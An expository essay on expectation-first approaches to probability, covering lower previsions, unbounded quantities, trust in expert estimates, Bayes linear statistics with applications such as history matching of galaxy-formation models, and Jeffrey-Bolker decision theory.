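De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, define an agent's *lower prevision* for a quantity as the highest price below which the agent will always buy, and the *upper prevision* as the lowest price above which it will always sell. At prices between the two, the agent has no preference. De Finetti requires the agent to name a single fair price however little it knows. De Cooman and Zaffalon object that this forced choice is arbitrary.

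Suppose 99% of patients are healthy and would test negative, and the other 1% are ill and would test positive. A patient's result is missing. If the laboratory loses results at random, the patient is still 99% likely to be healthy. If only positive results go missing, the patient is certainly ill. A doctor who has no idea why results go missing has no basis for choosing any particular probability of illness from 0 to 1. The lower prevision of a bet that pays £1 if the patient is ill is then £0, and the upper prevision is £1.

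A lower prevision is coherent if it meets three conditions. It is never below the smallest value of the quantity, it scales when the quantity is multiplied by a positive number, and the lower prevision of X + Y is at least the lower prevision of X plus that of Y. The third condition replaces de Finetti's additivity with an inequality because the distribution that is worst for X may not be worst for Y. Under M1, a ticket that pays £1,000 in a wet summer has a lower expectation of 0.3 (in thousands of pounds), from the first forecast. A liability of £1,000 in a flood has a lower expectation of −0.3, from the second. These add up to 0, but the ticket and the liability together have an expectation of at least 0.1 because no single distribution in M1 is worst for both.

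The theory reduces to de Finetti's when the upper and lower previsions of every quantity coincide, and event probabilities are then enough. De Cooman and Zaffalon start from lower previsions and derive lower probabilities from them, citing Walley's finding that prices for quantities are much more expressive than prices for events once beliefs are imprecise. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for AI agents, also uses lower expectations, in its case to rank actions.

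A defender of probabilities can correctly reply that every coherent lower prevision corresponds to exactly one closed, convex set of distributions, where *convex* means that the set contains all weighted averages of its members. An agent could store M1 as two distributions and calculate any lower expectation from them. So the comparison of M1 with M2 is an argument against bounds on the probabilities of events, but not against sets of distributions.

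Sets of distributions can record beliefs that lower expectations miss. Suppose two fields flood independently, each with probability 0.2 according to one forecaster and 0.8 according to another. If we average the forecasts equally, each field floods with probability 0.5, but both flood with probability 0.34 rather than the 0.25 that independence requires. A farmer who is sure that the fields are independent must therefore accept the two forecasts but not their averages. Lower expectations can't record this belief, because they are the same whether or not the set includes the averages.

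Prices also don't capture every preference. An agent that gives a flood probability zero might still prefer a free flood ticket to no ticket, although both have a price of 0. De Bock (2018), in *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces*, starts from the set of gambles an agent finds desirable, including every gamble that might win and cannot lose. The free ticket is then desirable even at probability zero. Zaffalon and Miranda see a practical benefit in such sets because they let an agent revise its beliefs without difficulty when an event of probability zero occurs.

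### Quantities without an upper limit

De Finetti developed his theory fairly completely for bounded quantities but did not take it far for unbounded ones. In *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2013) extend the theory to unbounded quantities and find that a complete set of probabilities may no longer determine an expectation.

Their first example amounts to tossing a fair coin until it lands heads. The number of tosses, N, is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The usual weighted sum gives N an expectation of 2, but an agent with exactly these probabilities can coherently assign N an expectation of 2 or any higher number.

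A lower price exposes the agent to a sure loss. Suppose the agent prices N at 1.5. A claim that pays N, capped at 3, is a combination of bets on the first two tosses, so the agent's probabilities fix its price at 1.75. An opponent can buy N from the agent for 1.5, sell the agent the capped claim for 1.75, and gain at least 0.25 however long the tossing lasts.

The same method does not work against a price of 3. The opponent would sell N to the agent for 3 and then need protection against a long run of tails. Any finite set of bets on events pays a limited amount, while N has no limit, so the agent always has some chance of making a profit. De Finetti's definition of coherence allows only finite sets of trades, so a price of 3 is coherent. If the payout stopped growing after 20 tosses, however, a coherent price would have to be within 0.000002 of 2.

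Some quantities have no finite price. If the payout is 2 to the power N, doubling with each toss, every finite price exposes the agent to a sure loss. Schervish and colleagues let the agent have an infinite prevision, which they interpret as a one-sided offer to buy at any finite price but sell at none. They prove that de Finetti's two tests of coherence, by trades and by penalties, still agree after this extension. They also describe a quantity that differs from 0 only on an event of probability zero, yet can coherently have a prevision of minus infinity.

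The same three researchers have shown that coherence can require an agent to value quantities differently even when they have the same distribution. For example, let A be 1 if an extra coin lands heads and N + 1 if it lands tails, and let B be 1 if the same coin lands tails and N + 1 if it lands heads. Each of A and B is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, exactly like N. But A + B always equals N + 2. If the agent gives all three the same finite price v, coherence requires v + v = v + 2, so v must be 2. An agent that prices N at 3 must therefore price at least one of A and B differently from N or suffer a sure loss.

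No price for the doubling payout lets an agent coherently value it the same as every other quantity with its distribution. Let A be 2 if the extra coin lands heads and twice the original payout if it lands tails, and let B be the same with heads and tails swapped. Both have the distribution of the original payout. Suppose the agent therefore assigns zero value to exchanging one original payout for A, and zero value to exchanging another for B. Together the two exchanges gain the agent exactly 2 however the coins land, so it has valued a sure gain of 2 at zero. In general, coherent previsions over a rich enough collection of unbounded quantities cannot give equal value to all quantities with the same distribution.

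This is a serious problem for the idea that an expectation is a function of a distribution. How much it matters in practice depends on whether anything an agent values is unbounded. Money is bounded, and any cap on the payout, however high, removes the contradiction.

### What countable additivity adds

As the cap rises, the capped payouts rise towards N, the number of tosses, and their expectations rise towards 2. We might therefore require the expectation of N to be 2, a continuity condition that a price of 3 violates. The corresponding condition for probabilities is *countable additivity*, which requires the probabilities of mutually exclusive events to add up over infinite sequences as well as finite collections.

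The mathematician Percy Daniell proved in 1918 that one can start from expectations and still obtain countable additivity. Suppose an additive expectation is defined on a suitably rich collection of quantities and is never negative for a quantity that is never negative. Suppose also that whenever a sequence of quantities falls to 0 in every world, their expectations fall to 0 too. Then the expectation is an average under a countably additive probability. Whittle includes a limit condition of this kind among his axioms, while Schervish and colleagues adapt Daniell's integral to expectations that need not satisfy it.

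Sometimes the condition holds automatically. Suppose the space of worlds is *compact*, which roughly means that it has no missing limit points and no direction in which worlds run off to infinity. A theorem that goes back to Frigyes Riesz shows that every additive expectation for quantities that vary continuously over such a space comes from a countably additive probability, as long as the expectation respects the ranges of those quantities. The agent described earlier set a price of 0 on a quantity that can take any value above 0 and up to 1. No countably additive distribution fits that price, because the limit point 0 is missing from the possible values. If 0 were included, the agent could be certain of it, and the price would fit a countably additive distribution.

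Without countable additivity, an agent can have strange beliefs. Suppose it thinks that somebody has picked a positive whole number without favouring any. It gives each number probability 0 and the whole collection probability 1, and nobody can exploit it with a finite set of bets. Now suppose there are two such picks, made independently. Whichever number the agent learns, it becomes certain that the other is larger, because the finitely many numbers that are not larger have total probability 0. It can foresee this before it learns either number.

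*Conglomerability* is the requirement that excludes such cases. Roughly, if an agent would accept a gamble after learning the answer to some question, whatever that answer was, it should accept the gamble before asking. Zaffalon and Miranda describe Walley's theory as essentially Williams's with this requirement added, and the two theories coincide when there are finitely many worlds. De Bock reports a drawback of the addition on infinite spaces, where Walley's version of coherence may allow no joint model that combines separate beliefs about two independent quantities in the standard way, while Williams's version always allows one.

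The strange beliefs that de Finetti's theory allows hardly matter to an agent that can state only finitely many previsions. For any finite list of coherent, finite previsions, some distribution over finitely many worlds matches them all as closely as we like. To match the price of 3 for N, for example, we can move a thousandth of the probability to a world with about 1,000 tosses. The strange beliefs are a defect in a theory of infinitely many judgements at once, but the defect comes from testing coherence with finite sets of trades and has little to do with putting expectations first. Kolmogorov, who started from probabilities, also had to introduce countable additivity as a separate axiom, which he defended as expedient.

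### Trusting an expert's estimates

People who rely on an expert seldom learn the expert's whole distribution. A client may hear only that a forecaster thinks a flood is at least 60% likely, or that the forecaster recommends a particular contract. The client can then narrow the forecaster's opinion only to a set of distributions, so the difference between probabilities and expectations matters again.

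*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a client defers to an expert exactly when the client would prefer to let the expert's opinions settle every decision. This condition, called *Value*, assumes that the expert would pursue the client's goals. Under *Reflection*, a traditional alternative, a client who learns the expert's probabilities should adopt them. That is impossible if the expert is *modest*, meaning unsure that its own opinions are the expert ones. A client who learns the expert's probabilities becomes certain that they are the expert's, which the expert doubts, so their opinions differ.

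Value can hold where Reflection fails. Suppose a client thinks worlds a and b are equally likely. The expert gives a a probability of 0.9 if the actual world is a, and gives b a probability of 0.8 if it is b. A client who learned that the expert's probability for a was 0.9 would become certain of a instead of adopting the expert's 0.9. But the expert is closer to the truth than the client in both worlds, so the client should be glad to let the expert make any decision for them.

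Dorst had earlier proposed a condition for trusting the expert's probabilities. If the client learns that the expert's probability for a statement is at least t, the client's own probability should become at least t. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows that logical inductors, processes that price mathematical sentences day by day, satisfy an approximate version of this condition with respect to their own future prices. Dorst strengthened the condition to cover conditional probabilities as well, and conjectured that the stronger condition was equivalent to Value.

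Dorst and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a counterexample that has three worlds, which we can label as summers. The forecaster's opinion depends on which summer is coming.

| Summer | Client's probability | Forecaster's probabilities (fine, wet, flood) | Contract pays | Forecaster's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 29 | 6.9 |
| Wet | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −3 | 0.3 |
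| Flood | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −13 | 0.6 |

The client trusts all the forecaster's probabilities, including the conditional ones. But the forecaster will recommend the contract in every summer, so the recommendation gives the client no new information. The client's own expectation of the contract is 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26, so the client would do better to refuse it.

*Total Trust*, the condition that does guarantee better decisions, covers estimates of every quantity. For every quantity X and every threshold t, if the client learns that the expert's expectation of X is at least t, the client's own expectation of X should become at least t. The contract violates this condition because the forecaster's estimate is certain to be at least 0.3, while the client's remains −0.26.

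Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent. The case of two options, A and B, shows why trust in estimates leads to good decisions, though the proof for more options is longer. The expert chooses A when its expectation of A − B is at least 0, and B otherwise. By Total Trust, the client expects A to do at least as well as B when the expert chooses A, and B to do at least as well as A when the expert chooses B. So the client expects the expert's choices to do at least as well as always taking A or always taking B.

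Conversely, if Total Trust fails, then for some X and t the client expects X to be worth less than t, given that the expert estimates it at t or more. Suppose the choice is between X and a fixed sum slightly below t. The expert will take X in exactly the cases where the client expects it to be worth less than the fixed sum, so the client would rather ignore the expert and take the sum.

The probability distributions over three possible summers form a triangle. Learning that an expert's estimate passes a threshold tells us which side of a straight line through the triangle the expert's distribution lies on. Thresholds for the probabilities of events give only lines parallel to a side, and conditional probabilities add lines through a corner. Thresholds for estimates can give any line. In the counterexample, a slanted line separates the client's distribution from all three of the forecaster's.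 The line that separates M1 from the extra distributions in M2, along which a wet summer is exactly 0.1 more probable than a flood, is also slanted.

Total Trust can also be justified without mentioning decisions. Dorst and colleagues prove that a client totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if the client expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than its own, unless the two are sure to agree. The client must expect this on every measure of accuracy under which each agent expects its own estimate to do better than any other particular number. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) examines how to measure an expert's accuracy over all quantities at once.

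A smaller expected squared error does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose a client gives three worlds probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In the first world the expert's probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and in each of the others the expert is certain of the truth. The client expects the expert to have a smaller squared error on every quantity. But the expert gives "not the first world" a probability of at least 0.4 in every world, and the client gives it 0.2. So the expert would always pay 30p for a bet that pays £1 if that statement is true, and the client would expect the bet to lose 10p. Those who think squared error is the only legitimate measure of accuracy must therefore give up the link between expected accuracy and good decisions.

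Value is a demanding standard, because it covers every possible decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) use it to ask when people should delegate decisions to AI systems. They prove that if a system's goals may differ from a person's, delegating every decision is rational only if the person would come to share the system's preferences on learning its beliefs and goals. Delegating a narrow range of decisions requires much less. Suppose a woman thinks rain is as likely as not, and knows that a system with her goals will give it a probability of 0.6 or 0.4. She believes the system is so underconfident that rain is certain if it gives 0.6 and impossible if it gives 0.4. She can safely let it handle a bet on rain, whatever the price. But if a ticket paying £1 for rain cost 90p, and she knew that the system's probability was 0.6,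 she would want to buy the ticket and the system would refuse.

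## How does an agent learn if it holds only expectations?

An agent with a full probability distribution usually learns by *conditioning*. It rules out the possible worlds that an observation contradicts, then scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1. An agent that holds only a few expectations has no single distribution to condition. It could condition every distribution that fits its expectations, but the answers may vary widely, and the amount of computation grows with the number of worlds.

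*Bayes linear statistics* is a way for such an agent to learn that takes less effort. Statisticians discussed early versions in the 1960s, and Michael Goldstein of Durham University developed them into a general method from 1981 onwards. His paper *Temporal coherence* gives two reasons why Bayesian analysis of complicated problems is hard: they are hard to think about, and analysing them fully is exhausting. He regards only the first as unavoidable.

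### Means, variances and covariances

The agent draws up a list of quantities and stores a mean for each, which is simply its expectation. It also stores a variance for each quantity and a covariance for each pair:

Var(X) = E[(X − E(X))²] and Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E(X))(Y − E(Y))].

The variance measures how far the agent expects X to fall from its mean. The covariance is positive if the agent expects X and Y to be high together and low together. Both are expectations of squares or products, so the agent still holds only expectations. The variances and covariances must also be consistent with each other, because no weighted sum of the quantities can have a negative variance. For 30 quantities, the agent needs 495 numbers (30 means, 30 variances and 435 covariances), far fewer than a full distribution can need.

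A distribution commits the agent to an expectation for the cube and every higher power of each quantity. In *Introduction to Bayes Linear Statistics*, Cumming and Vernon (2010) ask whether anyone who writes down a distribution believes all of these implicit claims.

Now suppose the agent will observe D and wants to learn about X. It faces de Finetti's squared penalty again, but this time it may wait for D before it announces a number, as long as it uses a rule of the form a + bD. The rule with the smallest expected penalty gives the *adjusted expectation* of X:

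E_D(X) = E(X) + [Cov(X, D)/Var(D)] × (D − E(D)).

The expected penalty under that rule is the *adjusted variance*:

Var_D(X) = Var(X) − Cov(X, D)²/Var(D).

When D is a list of observations, matrices replace the single numbers:

E_D(X) = E(X) + Cov(X, D) Var(D)⁻¹ (D − E(D)),
Var_D(X) = Var(X) − Cov(X, D) Var(D)⁻¹ Cov(D, X).

Suppose the farmer expects a field to yield 10 tonnes, with a variance of 4. A surveyor's estimate D equals the true yield X plus an error that has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with X. Then D has mean 10 and variance 4 + 1 = 5, and its covariance with X is 4. If the estimate is 13 tonnes, the farmer's new expectation is 10 + (4/5)(13 − 10) = 12.4, and the new variance is 4 − 16/5 = 0.8.

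A second survey of the same quality, with an unrelated error, gives 11 tonnes. The farmer applies the formulas again, starting from the mean of 12.4 and variance of 0.8, and gets a mean of about 11.8 and a variance of about 0.44. Processing both surveys at once gives the same answer.

The adjusted variance does not depend on what the agent observes. If the first survey had given 30 tonnes, the formulas would have moved the mean to 26 and still reduced the variance to 0.8. A sensible farmer would doubt the surveyor instead, but the stored numbers do not represent that doubt.

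The formulas can also be understood geometrically, by treating each quantity, measured from its mean, as an arrow whose squared length is its variance. Astfalck explains in *Some Recent and Rediscovered Developments in Bayes Linear Statistics* that the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the quantities. For the yield and the survey this is 4/√(4 × 5), or about 0.89, so the angle is about 27 degrees. The rules a + bD correspond to points on the line along D's arrow, and the best rule is the point nearest to the tip of X's arrow. The adjusted expectation is therefore the *projection* of X onto D, and the adjusted variance is the squared distance from that point to the tip. By Pythagoras's theorem, the yield's variance of 4 splits into 3.2 that the survey resolves and 0.8 that it does not.

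### When the answer matches conditioning

Conditioning also minimises the expected squared error, but it chooses among all functions of D, not just straight lines. The two methods therefore give the same estimate exactly when the best function of D is a straight line, and otherwise conditioning has the smaller expected error. For this reason, mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a software documentation page, describes the adjusted variance as an upper bound on the expected variance after conditioning, for any distribution consistent with the stored numbers.

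The best function is a straight line if the agent's beliefs about X and D are jointly Gaussian, meaning they follow a normal distribution in several dimensions. If the yield and the survey error are both Gaussian, conditioning on 13 gives a Gaussian distribution for the yield with mean 12.4 and variance 0.8.

The agreement extends well beyond Gaussian beliefs. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) works through standard models for proportions and counts, in which the mean after conditioning is a weighted average of the earlier mean and the average of the data. Astfalck, Bird and Williamson (2024), in *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference*, prove that the adjusted expectation matches conditioning whenever the conditional mean is linear in the data. They claim the same for the variance, but the adjusted variance matches only the average of the conditional variances over the possible results. Suppose an agent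 tosses a coin twice and starts with a uniform distribution over its chance of heads. After conditioning, the variance of that chance is 0.05 if the tosses differ and 0.0375 if they match. The adjusted variance is about 0.042 in both cases.

The methods also agree if the data are the indicators of a *partition*, a set of statements of which exactly one is true. Every function of such data is a weighted sum of the indicators, so restricting the agent to weighted sums excludes no functions. Suppose the probability of a flood is 0.2, of a flood warning 0.25, and of both 0.15. The covariance of the two indicators is 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the variance of the warning's indicator is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the warning comes, the adjusted expectation of a flood is 0.2 + (0.1/0.1875) × 0.75 = 0.6. Conditioning gives 0.15/0.25, which is also 0.6.

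Conditioning on a statement is thus one application of the linear formula. Goldstein concludes that Bayesian analysis is "a special case of no greater or lesser interest than any other". The mathematics supports calling it a special case, but whether it deserves more interest than the others depends on how badly the linear formula performs in those cases.

### Two ways to go wrong

Suppose D is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and X is D squared. Anyone who observes D can work out X exactly. But the covariance of X and D is E(D³) − E(D²)E(D) = 0, because positive and negative values cancel. The adjusted expectation of X therefore stays at 2/3, and the adjusted variance at 2/9, whatever the agent observes. The agent can fix this by adding D² to its list. The covariance of X and D² is 2/9, equal to the variance of D², so the formulas now return the right value of X with a variance of zero.

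The other failure produces an impossible answer. Suppose D is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 10, and A is the indicator of "D is at least 1", which has probability 2/3. The mean of D is 11/3, its variance is about 20.2, and its covariance with A is about 1.22. If the agent observes 10, the adjusted expectation of A is

2/3 + (1.22/20.2)(10 − 11/3) ≈ 1.05.

An agent that treated its adjusted expectation of 1.05 as a price would be sure to lose money, because it would pay £1.05 for a ticket that can never return more than £1. Its other adjusted expectations for A lie between 0 and 1 but are worse: about 0.45 after observing 0, when A is certainly false, and about 0.51 after observing 1, when A is certainly true.

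The agent's original beliefs were coherent, since they came from a probability distribution. The errors come from fitting a straight line to a relationship that jumps from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the agent lists the indicators of the three possible values of D instead of D, the data form a partition and all three answers are correct.

### Keeping answers within bounds

Astfalck and colleagues think that even very experienced practitioners would struggle to choose variances and covariances that always avoid impossible answers. Their *generalised Bayes linear inference* lets the agent declare which answers are admissible. The agent makes the usual linear adjustment and, if the result is inadmissible, replaces it with the nearest admissible answer. The adjusted variances and covariances determine which answer is nearest, so a quantity the agent is unsure about moves more readily than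 one it is sure about.

Astfalck and colleagues give a small example with two quantities that cannot be negative, each with a mean of 1 before the data arrive. The usual formulas then give adjusted means of 1.68 and −1.17. Replacing the negative number with zero would leave 1.68 and 0, but the new method gives 2.02 and 0, because the two quantities still have a positive covariance after the adjustment and raising the second also raises the first. The method also reduces the variances, and reduces them more the further the original answer lay outside the admissible region. The agent has to supply a further belief about how fast this reduction happens, although Astfalck and colleagues suggest a default.

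The statisticians tested the method on a computer model of how UK landowners would respond to subsidies for planting trees. The area planted can only grow over time, but ordinary linear predictions of it sometimes fell. They fitted their predictions to 366 runs of the model and tested them on two held-back runs. Requiring the predictions never to fall reduced the typical error from 2.86 to 1.72 million hectares for one policy and from 2.10 to 1.90 million for the other, and took about half a second of computing. Two runs are a small test. Better evidence comes from a simulation with six kinds of rising or flat curve, each repeated 100 times. The method was about as accurate there as a specialised competitor, except on a curve with a sudden step, and it was many times faster.

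For the indicator A, the method would replace 1.05 with 1, which happens to be right. It would leave the answers of 0.45 and 0.51 unchanged, because both are admissible probabilities. So the restriction removes a visible incoherence but does not recover the information lost by using a straight line.

The agent also keeps its unrestricted linear adjustment. When more data arrive, it updates that adjustment and applies the restriction again. Astfalck and colleagues do this so that the order in which the data arrive makes no difference. The numbers the agent stores can therefore still be incoherent, even though the ones it reports are admissible.

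### Does today's adjustment bind tomorrow's belief?

The agent also needs a reason to believe the number the formulas produce. The usual argument for conditioning is that it keeps an agent's plans consistent. As *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) summarises it, the agent starts with preferences over acts whose results are uncertain, and the plans it makes beforehand must agree with the choices it makes after learning something. Under standard axioms, conditioning is the only update rule that meets this requirement.

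Goldstein rejects the assumption that today's preferences can settle tomorrow's. In de Finetti's theory, the conditional probability of B given A is the price of a *called-off bet*, a ticket that pays £1 if B is true and is refunded if A is false. The agent accepts that price today, but it need not be the price the agent will put on B after learning A, because by then the agent may have had new ideas or come across facts it never thought to list. Goldstein compares the two sets of beliefs to those of Doctor Jekyll today and Mister Hyde tomorrow, which may each be coherent but have nothing to do with each other.

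Goldstein's *temporal sure preference principle* connects an agent's current preferences to its future ones. If the agent knows now that tomorrow it will not strictly prefer penalty B to penalty A, it should not strictly prefer B to A today. Goldstein describes the principle as often reasonable but not a requirement of rationality. For example, Jekyll might have good reason to ignore a preference that he knows Hyde will have.

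Let E_T(X) be the expectation the agent will actually hold at a later time T, once it has seen D. Today, E_T(X) is itself an unknown number. Let F be any other number that the agent will know by then. At time T, the agent will prefer the penalty for announcing E_T(X) to the penalty for announcing F, because that is how de Finetti defined an expectation. The agent knows this now, so by the principle it must today judge that

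E[(X − E_T(X))²] ≤ E[(X − F)²].

This inequality has a strong consequence. If the later error X − E_T(X) were correlated with D, the agent could add a suitable multiple of D − E(D) to E_T(X) and expect a smaller penalty. But the agent will know that sum by time T, so the inequality rules this out. The later error must therefore be uncorrelated with D, which means that E_T(X) has the same covariance with D as X has. It also has the same mean as X, by a similar argument. The best linear forecast of the later belief is then the same as the best linear forecast of X itself:

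E_T(X) = E_D(X) + R,

where R has an expectation of zero today and is uncorrelated with D.

The figure of 12.4 tonnes is therefore a forecast of what the farmer will think after a survey result of 13 tonnes. The actual belief may be 11 if the farmer also notices signs of blight. Williamson and Goldstein (2015), in *Posterior Belief Assessment*, divide the original variance into three parts. Of the farmer's variance of 4, the survey accounts for 3.2. If the farmer expects further thought and evidence to account for another 0.3, the other 0.5 is uncertainty that will remain at time T.

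The result is weaker than it may look, because R need not average zero for each observation. In the example with 0, 1 and 10, an agent that sees D will end up with the correct value of A. The differences between that value and the adjusted expectation are about −0.45, 0.49 and −0.05. They average zero and are uncorrelated with D, as the result requires, but an agent that knows D can predict each one. So Goldstein's argument permits even the adjusted "probability" of 1.05. If the data form a partition, however, R must have an expectation of zero given every possible observation, so the conditional expectation is the agent's best forecast of its later belief in each case.

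The usual argument gives a definite rule for updating, but it requires an agent that can list everything it might learn and commit itself in advance. A gambler at a roulette table can reasonably be described this way, but for a scientist who may realise next month that a model was wrong, Goldstein's weaker conclusion is easier to accept. Troffaes and Goldstein go further in *Foundations for Temporal Reasoning Using Lower Previsions Without a Possibility Space*, treating future beliefs as random quantities without listing any possible worlds.

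Williamson and Goldstein also apply the argument to full Bayesian analyses in which the analyst does not believe every assumption. They analyse a statistical model of ocean temperature under several defensible sets of assumptions and treat the resulting estimates as data in the linear formula. They prove that the combined estimate has an expected squared error no greater than that of the original analysis, whether the target is the truth or the belief the analyst will finally hold. Assigning a probability to each set of assumptions would require the analyst to suppose that one set is true. The linear method avoids this, but it needs means and covariances for the estimates, which are not easy to judge.

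### Searching a model of the universe

One of the largest applications is to Galform, a computer model of how galaxies form. In *Galaxy Formation*, Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2014) wanted to find every combination of values for its 17 inputs that would reproduce the observed numbers of galaxies at different brightnesses. One run took about 20 hours. Trying only the highest and lowest value of each input would take 2¹⁷, or 131,072, runs, which is about 300 years of computing if they are done one at a time.

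They used an *emulator*, a statistical stand-in that predicts the model's output at settings nobody has tried. The stored beliefs are the mean and variance of the output at each setting, together with covariances that are larger for settings close to each other. After some real runs, the linear formulas give an adjusted expectation and variance for every other setting almost instantly. The researchers then calculate an *implausibility* for each setting:

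I² = (observation − adjusted expectation)² / (adjusted variance + variance of the model's own error + variance of the measurement error).

They discard settings where I is large, run the model again at some of the remaining ones, and fit a better emulator there. This procedure is called *history matching*, after a practice in the oil industry. A setting remains either because it fits well or because the emulator's prediction there is still too uncertain to rule it out.

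None of the first 993 runs was acceptable. The first round of exclusions left 14.9% of the input space, and further rounds reduced this to 5.9%, 1.6%, 0.26% and 0.039%. In the end, 306 runs passed the strictest test, and each was a better match than any the cosmologists had found before.

A cosmologist helped specify the variance of the model's own error by describing the model's known faults as variances and covariances. Judgements in that form go straight into the formula, without anyone choosing a distribution for them. Vernon and colleagues expect that a full Bayesian analysis could have reached similar results to the Bayes linear approach, but with considerably more effort. That is a plausible judgement by people who know both methods, but they did not run the comparison.

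Physicists have since taken up the method. In *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) applied it to two models of how quarks and gluons turn into detectable particles after a collision. They compared the models, which have 19 and 23 adjustable parameters, with 432 measurements, using 800 runs in each round. The surviving region shrank to about 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the original volume for one model and about 10⁻¹³ for the other. These figures are rough because each volume was estimated from a box drawn around the surviving runs. At the late stages, the runs matched at least 390 of the 432 measurements.

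For some pairs of parameters in the first model, the surviving settings clustered in two separate places. A conventional search for a single best fit could settle in one cluster and miss the other. Iskauskas and colleagues also set the cut-off for implausibility without specifying a distribution. They used the rule that, for any distribution with a single peak, at least 95% of the probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean. They did use a probabilistic method to decide how quickly the covariance between settings should fall with distance, choosing an estimate that maximises a probability density.

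*Bayes linear estimator in the general linear model* (2025) studies Bayes linear estimation in regression, where an analyst estimates the coefficients that relate an outcome to several inputs. To compute the best linear estimate, the analyst needs only the expected squares and products of the coefficients and the expected size of the noise.

### Is the choice of quantities arbitrary?

The method's strength is that the agent decides what to put on its list, but critics can fairly object that its conclusions then depend on that decision. Conditioning gives the same result whether the agent learns that D is 10 or that D takes the largest of its three values, while the linear formula's result depends on which numbers label those values. Recording the values 0, 1 and 10 by rank, as 0, 1 and 2, changes the adjusted expectation of A from 1.05 to 1.17 when D takes its largest value, and from 0.45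 to 0.17 when D takes its smallest.

Cumming and Vernon reply that the agent can add higher powers of its quantities whenever it has beliefs about them. In principle this removes the problem, because with enough functions of the data on the list, the projection comes as close as we like to the conditional expectation. If the data can take only finitely many values, a list of indicators is enough. But the list grows quickly. Thirty quantities together with all their squares and pairwise products make 495 entries, and a table of their variances and covariances has 122,760 numbers, although some of these determine others. Many of the numbers involve fourth powers, about which few people have any opinion.

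A full Bayesian analysis involves arbitrary choices too. Cumming and Vernon point out that statisticians often pick families of distributions for ease of calculation. The chosen distribution gives consistent results when the data are relabelled, but the choice may have been no better justified than the choice of a list.

The agent can also use the adjusted variance as an overall measure of what its list fails to capture, provided the stored numbers are right. In the example where X is D squared, the variance stays at 2/9, so the agent knows that it has learned nothing. In the example with 0, 1 and 10, the adjusted variance of A is about 0.15, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 0.4. The agent can't tell from either figure which quantity to add to its list.

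In practice, people choose the list to suit their purpose and then test it. Iskauskas and colleagues used only 50 to 70 of their 432 outputs in each round, chosen to account for at least 95% of the variation in every kind of measurement. They started each emulator with the parameters, their squares and their products, then dropped terms that explained little. They checked the emulators against runs they had held back, and judged the final settings on all 432 outputs. Leaving an output off the list was fairly safe there, because a setting that fails on one output is excluded however well it matches the others.

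Williamson and Goldstein identify a different drawback, which is that an analyst who uses only Bayes linear methods cannot include a full distribution where one is available, or use the powerful software that statisticians have built for distributions. An agent that knows the exact odds of a lottery, for instance, would have to reduce them to a mean and a variance before using them. It could preserve the odds by listing an indicator for each outcome, but it would then be storing a probability distribution.

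## Can an agent have expected utilities without a utility function?

An agent choosing between options needs to estimate how good each one would be, and the usual estimate is an *expected utility*. A *utility function* assigns every possible world a number for how good that world is by the agent's standards, and an option's expected utility is the expectation of that number. An agent could instead hold its expected utilities directly, as de Finetti's agent holds its prices, without using a utility function.

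### Desirability attached to events

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out a theory of this kind in 1965. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, explained how both utilities and probabilities follow from an agent's preferences. In the *Jeffrey-Bolker theory*, an *event* is anything the agent thinks might be true, such as "the field floods" or "I sell the farm". Every event has a probability, P, and a *desirability*, U, which measures how much the agent would welcome the news. If A and B cannot both be true, then

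U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of "A or B" therefore lies between the desirabilities of A and B, closer to that of the more probable one. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, treats this averaging as the principle underlying all the main theories of expected utility.

Suppose the farmer cares only about the crop, which is worth 10 in a fine summer, 6 in a wet one and 1 in a flood, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The desirability of "no flood" is then (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6)/0.8 = 8.5. On the probabilities-first view, the farmer calculates this conditional expectation from the values and probabilities of fine and wet summers. But the farmer could also start with 8.5 as the value of "no flood", without having distinguished fine summers from wet ones. If the farmer also values "flood" at 1 and the coming summer as a whole at 7, the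 probability of a flood must be (8.5 − 7)/(8.5 − 1) = 0.2.

Bolker's axioms assume that the agent can divide any event further. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) gives the example of a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may or may not get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. The agent can keep dividing events this way without ever reaching a complete world, so it never needs to assign a value to one.

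Savage's theory, better known among economists, separates *states*, which the agent does not control, from *outcomes*, which have utilities. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state. Savage used the swim as an example of an outcome, but Broome objects that its value depends on the probability of cramp, so it is no more basic than any other event. Savage's agent must also rank every possible assignment, even one that brings fine weather if a coin lands heads. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay that compares the two theories, adds that Savage's agent has no probabilities for its own acts. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, "I sell the farm" is an event like any other, and the agent never has to rank things it considers impossible.

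Bradley reconciles the two theories by deriving both from a larger theory that also assigns values to conditional prospects, such as "if it rains, the trip is off". *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) builds on the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to model agents that start describing their options in more detail, because each more detailed description is also an event that can have a probability and a desirability.

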